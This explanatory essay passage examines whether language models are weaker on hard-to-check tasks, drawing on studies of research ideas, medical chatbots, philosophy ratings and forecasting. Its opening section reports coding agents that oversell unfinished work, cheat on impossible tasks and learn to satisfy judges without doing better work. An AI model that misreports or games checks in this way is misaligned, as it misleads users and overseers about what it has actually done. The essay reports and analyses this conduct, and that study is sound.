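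Reviewers' ratings were also a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A reviewer who relies on a write-up is in much the same position as a rater who sees only a polished answer. Greenblatt got better reviews by telling the reviewer to distrust the write-up and naming the type of cheating to look for. These and other measures solved roughly 80% of one problem and half of another, but designing them took human judgment.

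Greenblatt tentatively calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. To Greenblatt, the behaviour looks more like a jumble of habits that earned good marks in training than a plan to deceive anyone. The main suspected cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. If a model skipped a difficult step without mentioning it and still earned good marks, training would have reinforced the omission.

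The rubric experiments make this explanation plausible, because small models in them learned to satisfy a judge without doing better work. The experiments can't show that the same thing happened to Claude, since only Anthropic knows how it graded Claude's training tasks.

Greenblatt also gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, these problems would be greatly reduced on tasks comparable to those in the post, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness. He gave a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, where experts often disagree and no program can settle the matter. If he is right on both counts, models will improve most where users can see the improvement. Users would then have good reason to trust them more on code, but would probably trust them more on everything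 else too.

### Lack of skill, commercial pressure and newer models

Some of this may be incompetence. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt concedes that many of the examples are ambiguous in this way.

When asked, the agents immediately admit that they didn't finish. This is the best evidence that more than a lack of skill is involved, because they must have been able to work out that the job was unfinished. But the question may have prompted a check that they would not otherwise have made, just as people find mistakes in their own writing when someone asks whether they are sure. The cause matters because greater skill would reduce innocent mistakes, but it might only make reports more persuasive if the model has learned to oversell its work.

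Companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, since half-finished programming jobs annoy paying customers. Greenblatt expects this incentive to fix the easily noticed versions fairly soon, but doubts that it will be enough for the rest. Someone whose new computers don't work will complain, but the user whose sister sent a brief, polite reply has no obvious reason to, even if the advice was poor. If companies only improve grading for the tasks customers check, the advice may not improve at all. A method that made models more careful in general could help with both, provided that care learned on checkable tasks carries over.

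Newer models may already behave differently. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5 did, and attributed most of the change to the newer model's ability to work with more text at once. Opus 4.6 also cheated more, though Greenblatt had started giving it tasks where cheating was more likely.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, called it the company's best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". (A system card is a company's description of a model and its safety tests.) Greenblatt, working only from public documents, guessed that the model was only somewhat better. It still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. Greenblatt also points out that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had been favourable, and that companies work to improve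 the measures they report.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, a still later model, is better at checking its own work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company advises developers to remove verification instructions written for older models, because they make the new one check too much. Better checking would address several of Greenblatt's complaints, including the missing tests. But this is Anthropic's description of its own model, and a model can check its work thoroughly and still oversell what it found. A better test would give old and new models the same long, hard-to-check tasks and have experts compare each final report with the work itself.

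## Are models in fact weaker where answers are hard to check?

Undetected errors and training for approval can both make models' answers look better than they are, but neither shows how skilled models are on hard-to-check questions. A model that oversells its work may still be good at it. People who think models are weaker on these questions usually rely on an argument about training.

### Verifier's law

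According to Wei's verifier's law, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The law has five conditions, which the table applies to the program that sorts photographs and the letter to the sister.

| Condition | Sorting photographs | Letter to the sister |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, weeks to years |
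| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | No, she can get only one letter |
| The check tracks real quality closely | Fairly well, with good tests | No, her reply depends on much else |
| It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Only by opinion |

Wei thinks the conditions matter mainly because training proceeds in small steps, and a checkable task allows a great many steps that each carry a lot of information. A rough calculation shows how much a bad judge costs. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and makes a mistake on a share ε of them, whichever kind they are. Right answers then pass with probability 1 − ε and wrong ones with probability ε, so

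average lead of right answers over wrong ones = 1 − 2ε

An answer key makes no mistakes, so it gives right answers their full scoring advantage over wrong ones, while a judge who guesses gives them none. If a judge does better than guessing but still makes random mistakes, training needs more marked answers to detect that advantage. The number needed grows in proportion to ε(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the judge's error rate. A judge who is wrong 40% of the time needs about 43 times as many as one who is wrong 10% of the time. Random mistakes eventually cancel out, but if a judge consistently prefers warm prose, more marking only trains the model to write more warmly.

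Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This supports the law only for easy-to-check tasks. Wei also notes that it is hard for a benchmark to become popular without a quick, agreed way to check answers, so there were hardly any benchmarks on which models could have shown progress at hard-to-check work.

The law is about what developers can check, which may differ from what users can check. *Rethinking Verifiability* uses competition mathematics as an example. A developer who has the answer key can mark thousands of attempts at old problems. Someone who later brings the model a new problem has no key, and the paper argues that checking the answer is then almost as hard as solving the problem. Medicine may be similar, since a developer could train a model on old cases with known diagnoses, while a patient with a new complaint can't check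 the model's diagnosis. So a question can be hard for the user to check even in a field where models are strong. Neither the developer nor the user has an answer key for the letter.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics meets Wei's conditions better than almost any other field, and models made great progress in it in 2026. That October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

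Many of the proofs came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, says around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Papers with Lean code are surely safer, but the withdrawals are weak evidence of that. All three resulted from a single mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without it anyway.

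Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but people also have to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and some of that code proved intermediate results. For the longest proofs, comparing the formal statement with the intended one can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions.

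The release fits verifier's law, but the law doesn't explain all of it. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". For the ten earlier results OpenAI announced in August, the model translated its arguments into Lean only after finding them (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Models have therefore learned to produce good arguments in a form that no program can mark directly and that can take an expert weeks to check. But a proof is either right or wrong, and mathematicians nearly always come to agree on which, so success with written proofs is much weaker evidence of competence on questions where experts wouldn't agree.

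Apart from their role in training, checks let people discard a model's failed answers. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI could set the failures aside because people and programs can tell a proof from a failed attempt. If a model gave superb advice on family quarrels at the same rate, nobody could tell which advice was superb.

Some answers that used to be hard to check are also becoming easier to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers. Two years earlier, that would have taken a Lean expert a great deal of work.

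### Scoring what nobody can check

Measuring a model's skill requires someone to mark its answers, and nobody can do that reliably on a hard-to-check task. Until recently, researchers had little material for testing models in philosophy. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, highlights two resources for the subject, Project Gutenberg (a free library of old books) and PhilPapers (an index of philosophical writing). Neither is strictly a benchmark, as the review acknowledges.

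When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can still grade the arguments about it. For example, philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a version limited to finite cases. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers and a few colleagues rated each critique by hand for qualities including correctness and how successfully it attacked its target.

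Models then rated the same critiques. One of the scores looks at pairs of critiques of the same text and penalises a model for ranking them differently from the human rater:

penalty for a pair = |human rating of A − human rating of B| if the order is wrong, otherwise 0

Confusing a superb critique with a hopeless one counts as a larger error than confusing two similar ones. More capable models did better, but reasoning at length before answering usually didn't help, even though reasoning models had recently made rapid progress in mathematics and code.

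Style may explain some of the models' success. In this collection, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognising who wrote each critique. Emery Cooper supplied most of the ratings, and the ranking of models measures agreement with Cooper alone.

A panel depends less on one person's taste. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models play a game that philosophy students use to pass the time. One player defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and then someone repairs the definition. For example, when a game was defined as "an activity done for fun", a model objected that a stressed professional poker player is still playing a game.

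Five raters, all philosophy graduate students or study authors, judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. In longer games between three other models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but by Opus's ratings they stopped getting more accurate after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Better definitions have fewer counterexamples, which could explain some of that fall, but the flat accuracy ratings suggest that the models had mostly run out of good objections. The study has no counterexamples written by philosophers for comparison, and the raters might have rejected many of those too.

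Another common measure is agreement with specialists, and by this measure Opus 4.5 looks like a specialist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with individual raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, while the raters' agreement with one another ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus was about as good as a philosopher at predicting which counterexamples another philosopher would like, but it accepted counterexamples much more readily, which the agreement scores alone don't show.

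Agreement also depends on which specialist the researchers pick. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, note that judges with different views of what law is can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents. A model would also lose marks for noticing a flaw that every specialist had missed. Cooper guarded against this by rechecking the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models.

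Rubrics make marking more uniform, but they cover only what their writers thought to include. This was the problem with the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. The most reliable way to judge research ideas is to carry them out and score the results, but this is far slower.

### One task and fourteen requirements

A test that records only success or failure can also hide progress. The LessWrong post that reported "some consensus" that models are bad at hard-to-verify tasks describes a small experiment on this. Its author gave each of twelve models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, the same task three times.

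The task was to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on making AI safer through debate. A small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels it sees, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

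The GPT-3 model lost track of the task almost immediately. GPT-4 built neither the network nor the game correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo often left empty placeholders for the hardest parts. o1 produced the first real version of the debate, in one of its three attempts. o3 and GPT-4.1 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. One lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards most attempts succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

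Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed under pass-or-fail grading, so the ability seems to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others. Since it must meet all of them to pass, its chance of passing is that probability raised to the 14th power.

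| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

A model can go from meeting 7 requirements to meeting 11, and someone who wants a working program may not notice much difference. The author suspects something similar happens when researchers ask models for new research ideas. Each new model's ideas still need heavy repair, so the researchers conclude that models aren't improving, though each batch may be closer to useful than the last.

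The second claim is that a task can look uncheckable only because the attempts are bad. In 2023, a check on this task would have given almost every attempt the same score. Training relies on differences between attempts' scores, and if one attempt in a thousand passes, a batch of eight will contain no pass more than 99% of the time. Partial credit solves this only once models start to earn some. By the time o1 produced half-working versions, scoring against the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

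Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from one task, which was mostly code. To write such a list, someone has to know what a correct result looks like, which was possible here because the original paper describes it. Nobody could write a list like that for a letter meant to end a quarrel. The second claim therefore applies best to tasks that are hard to check because they are long and complicated, and hardly at all to tasks where people dispute the standard or can't see the alternative. The first claim is more general, and gives a reason to distrust anyone's impression, even an expert's, that models have made no progress at conceptual work.

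### Does skill carry over from code?

If training on checkable tasks also improved a model's judgment elsewhere, verifier's law would matter much less. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision-making, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that people underrate this possibility. Even in programming, some qualities are hard to check, such as whether code is simple, well documented and easy to maintain, and Gooen says models are improving at those too.

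Gooen offers no measurements. In the METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, which suggests that these skills lag behind. They could still be improving, but the improvement might have a narrower cause than better judgment. One LessWrong commenter on the essay suggests that large software projects are difficult less because they require a great strategist than because of problems such as keeping enough of the project in memory.

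Gooen also argues that strategic thinking is easier to check than it looks. Researchers could have a model predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought, score its forecasts, or test it in a strategy game such as Civilization V. They could also check its arguments for consistency, though that is a weaker test. Gooen adds that human strategists are just as hard to check, which is a fair point when choosing between them and a model but has no bearing on how good the model is.

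There is also a plausible way for skills learned on checkable questions to transfer to hard-to-check ones. *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that training on checkable answers rewards a model for noticing partway through that it has gone wrong and going back. If this became a general habit, it would help the model judge philosophical arguments or draft a difficult letter. The results from Cooper and colleagues give mixed support. Newer and stronger models judged arguments better, even though heavier training to please users could have made them worse. But stronger models differ in many ways besides their training on mathematics and code. Extended reasoning, where models would use such a habit, also made little difference. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and noisy ratings could hide a modest benefit.

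A cleaner test would start with two copies of one model and train only one of them on problems with answer keys. Experts would then compare the two copies' answers to open-ended questions without knowing which copy wrote which. If they preferred the trained copy's answers, that would show that the skill had carried over, at least on the kinds of question they saw.

### What specialists notice

People who know a field well often find a model's conceptual work weak when others admire it. Cooper and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A text claims to derive the moral conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to marry her, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique replies that the argument fails because the first premise "already contains an 'ought'".

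The objection is mistaken, because the first premise is only about what somebody believes, and a person can report a moral belief without making any moral claim. The trouble is in the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including the moral ones. Three human raters scored the strength of the objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The objection sounds right to anyone who half remembers that philosophers distrust a step from "is" to "ought". A reader without training in philosophy could easily agree with Opus, and nothing would happen afterwards to correct them.

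The philosophers in the counterexample game saw similarly plausible responses from Opus 4.5, which usually quoted the exact words of a definition and proposed a refinement. When it argued that make-believe without rules is a game, it cited developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five raters thought it was simply wrong. The raters' own comments were often only a line, such as "seems totally fine", so someone who judged by care and thoroughness would have preferred Opus's verdicts.

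Specialists may also be too harsh. They may expect more than the task needs, or mark down writing they recognise as a model's, and Cooper and colleagues say such writing is often easy to recognise. Drucker and Mahowald's raters also had low agreement with each other, which is another reason not to treat any single expert's verdict as the truth. But when a rater's verdict on whether a counterexample was valid differed from Opus's, the rater was stricter in 96 of 108 cases. Ordinary differences of opinion would have split more evenly.

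Lay readers could already mistake GPT-3's writing for a philosopher's when a model of the same family was still writing visibly bad code. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, studies found that GPT-3 could write philosophical texts comparable to those of professionals such as Daniel Dennett, and that non-experts had even more trouble than experts identifying the model's texts. Recognising an author is different from judging an argument, and a short passage of philosophy is easier to imitate than a whole program is to write. Still, the GPT-3 model in the debate experiment couldn't keep a program on track long enough to build the first part.

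## What happens when impressive answers are tested later?

Even a panel of philosophers can only offer opinions of a model's argument. In some other fields, people form an opinion before the result is known, so researchers can later compare the two. The UK trial of personal advice attempted this, but measured only general well-being. Research proposals, medical cases and forecasts have clearer results.

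### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts on language technology compared research ideas from other experts with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI ideas significantly more novel. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested 43 of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system.

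Forty-three researchers each chose topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy, and received a random idea within them. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, which took them 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their average scores with the scores the same ideas received as proposals, on a scale from 1 to 10.

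| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on each measure, which is strong evidence that the first ratings overstated their quality. The evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones is much weaker, because with only 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. Si and colleagues did find a significant human lead on every measure except novelty when they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas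 in general.

One reason for the fall is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might not work at all. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. They gave one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods, problems that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

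Differences in how people carried out the ideas seem to explain little of the fall. Six AI proposals had promised studies with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic scoring. The first reviewers had liked the human studies, but leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions. Researchers with AI ideas also worked an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group. Even so, reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for sticking to the original idea.

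### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Ideas picked for their high scores would tend to score lower when rated again, but Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out within each group. The AI ideas' initial lead was also too large to be plausibly due to chance, especially on expected effectiveness. Stricter reviewing may explain about a third of the AI ideas' 1.98-point fall in overall score, since the human ideas' overall score also fell, by 0.63. If strictness were the only cause, the human ideas should have fallen as far as the AI ideas.

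The AI ideas had already gone through a different kind of selection before any human saw them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. In Cunningham's terms, an idea's appeal on paper is its quality plus its polish. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, polish will account for about half of the top idea's lead over an average one, and that half will disappear when the idea is carried out. If human reviewers respond to the same polish as the ranking system, they will overrate the winners, even though nobody used the reviewers' scores to choose them.

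This would be a form of regression to the mean, but also a cause of the illusion. Preference training favours appealing answers in much the same way. The human experts presumably chose among their own ideas too, but from far fewer than 4,000. The study can't show how much of the fall came from this selection, because nobody carried out a random sample of the ideas the system rejected.

First ratings were also poor at predicting which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, reviewers were about right about the novelty, excitement and effectiveness of the human ideas, but they could hardly tell the good ones from the bad. Some of this may be noise, since only a few people reviewed each project, but it suggests that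 experts' first impressions are a weak guide to research ideas, whether they come from people or AI.

All of the ideas were about how to prompt language models, and researchers can test such ideas with few resources. Proposals that need new equipment or years of data could fare better or worse.

### People with a medical chatbot

Researchers can test medical answers using invented cases for which doctors have agreed the correct answers in advance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used ten such cases in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. One participant might play a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

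Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
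|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | More often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people who used other sources than for people who used the models. So access to a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time did not help people identify conditions, and may have made them worse at it.

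The models' ignorance can't be the main reason, because the same models named a relevant condition in nearly every case when they had the full text. But they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of their chats with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16. Participants added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

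Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

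The models also contributed to these failures. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would also have asked about symptoms they hadn't mentioned, since patients often don't know which ones matter. Even by themselves, the models identified the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

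The models' performance on medical exams gave a misleading first impression in this study. The researchers compared each model's answers to exam questions about the relevant conditions with the results of people using that model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. Simulated patients, played by another model in place of the human participants, also gave too favourable a picture, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

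The experiment took place in late 2024. Newer models probably know more medicine and may be better at asking questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher exam scores would help real users. Participants were also acting out an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to think clearly.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tests judgment more directly, because nobody knows the right answer when the model responds. The usual measure is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

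Brier score = (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance:

It rains: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

It stays dry: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster's Brier score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, one who says 90% will average 0.25, and one who claims to be certain of rain will average 0.30. Warm prose and a confident tone don't affect the score, which makes forecasting the best available test of whether a model reasons well about questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

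### Models against the best human forecasters

Researchers usually compare models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions still open when the forecaster answers, so a model can't have read the outcome in its training data. The best models then trailed the superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models had already overtaken the typical member of the public. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

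The gap between AI systems and superforecasters may have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The superforecasters in that comparison had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

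Some of the benchmark's questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price, so a system could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The analysis corrects for making 527 comparisons, and this makes a real advantage hard to prove, but a good score on these questions is still weak evidence of independent judgment. Copying can't explain the models' success on the benchmark's other questions, which concern data such as economic statistics. But looking up figures and past rates of change helps with those questions, and computers have an advantage at that.

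A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems (the bots) on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season so far. A score of zero would mean equal performance, and a negative score means the Pros did better. These scores use a different scale from the Brier score.

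| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros won the latest round, published on 1 December 2026, by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the separate Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

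The tournament also guards against regression to the mean. In the spring, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions that only bots had answered, then compared it with the Pros on 99 others. Bots chosen because of lucky results would have needed luck again to do well. Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

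The best bots are specialised systems rather than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant or out of date and combines forecasts from several models. In the spring, Metaculus also ran 65 simpler bots, most of which were a single model given a standard prompt and news, and none reached the top ten. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A chatbot's forecasts are therefore likely to be somewhat worse than the tournament results suggest.

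### From questions with a result to questions without one

Research ideas and medical exam scores gave too favourable a first impression, but the best systems' forecasts have held up about as well as those of the best humans. The age of the experiments may explain some of this difference, so it doesn't establish that models can be trusted on forecasts and not on ideas. The research ideas and medical conversations came from 2024 models, and forecasting bots were also well behind the Pros that year. Repeating either experiment with current models might find a smaller gap between initial promise and later results, just as repeating the developer trial with newer tools produced a different result.

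The forecasting results show that models can reason well even when their answers can't be checked immediately, since some of the questions took months to resolve. But the bots' makers eventually receive scores and can drop methods that fail. The system that generated research ideas had no experimental results to learn from. Si and colleagues suggest supplying them, so that each round of experiments improves the next round of ideas. Nobody could do that for an argument in philosophy, which has no experimental results.

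An argument in philosophy is like a research proposal that nobody ever carries out. Readers can judge whether it sounds original and convincing, as the reviewers could with the AI ideas. If a model presents the most convincing of many drafts, part of what makes that draft convincing will be polish, and no experiment will correct for it. The drop of nearly two points came from one system and one narrow kind of idea, so it can't be used to adjust ratings of AI work in general. But it shows that experts can overrate AI work in their own field when they have only the text to judge.

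The medical experiment raises a different problem for untested questions, because users may not get the right answer even from a model that can produce it. The user who asks about a quarrel with their sister decides what to mention, and may leave out the worst thing they said. In the medical cases, the researchers could trace what was missing because doctors had written down the full story, but there is no such record of the quarrel.

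Advice about the quarrel also requires a causal forecast, which the tournaments seldom test. A causal forecast estimates how much difference an action would make, such as the user sending a letter. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance that the sisters will be speaking by spring if the user sends the letter. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that the letter helps, because people may be more likely to write when a quarrel is mild, and mild quarrels tend to end anyway.

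Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think models still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions. Performance also varies by subject. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, within the year. AI then solved one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander points to many similar underestimates of AI progress.

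Causal forecasts are difficult to score because the alternative never happens. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe what happens with and without the change. The real world is harder to predict than the game, but the experiment could give a first estimate of how much less accurate models are at predicting the effects of a choice than at predicting events.

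## How well can users tell when a model is right?

To test whether users can tell when a language model is right, researchers show people a model's answer, ask how likely it is to be right, and compare these estimates with an answer key. In these experiments, users tend to overestimate how often models are right, and they trust wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

### Two scores for confidence

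Suppose a user reads 100 answers from a model and gives each either a 90% or a 60% chance of being right. (The numbers are invented.)

| User's confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Each row counts in proportion to its number of answers:

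calibration error = 0.6 × |90% − 70%| + 0.4 × |60% − 50%| = 16 percentage points

A perfectly calibrated user would score zero. The measure ignores direction, so a user who was too doubtful by the same amounts would also score 16.

Discrimination compares every right answer with every wrong one. There are 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which makes 2,356 pairs. The user had more confidence in the right answer in 840 pairs and equal confidence in both in 1,156. Counting ties as half:

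discrimination = (840 + 578) ÷ 2,356 ≈ 0.60

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Research papers usually call this number the AUC.

The user could remove the calibration error by saying 70% instead of 90% and 50% instead of 60%. Discrimination would stay at 0.60, because the user would still trust the same answers more than the others. To improve it, they would have to notice signs in individual answers of whether they are right. If they have time to check only 40 answers and pick the ones they trust less, they will find 20 of the 38 errors, compared with about 15 if they pick at random.

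### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured both scores for three models current at the time. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, the answers came with the model's ordinary explanation. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others got trivia.

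The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence, which users never see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so the probability it gives to its chosen answer can serve as a measure of this confidence. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

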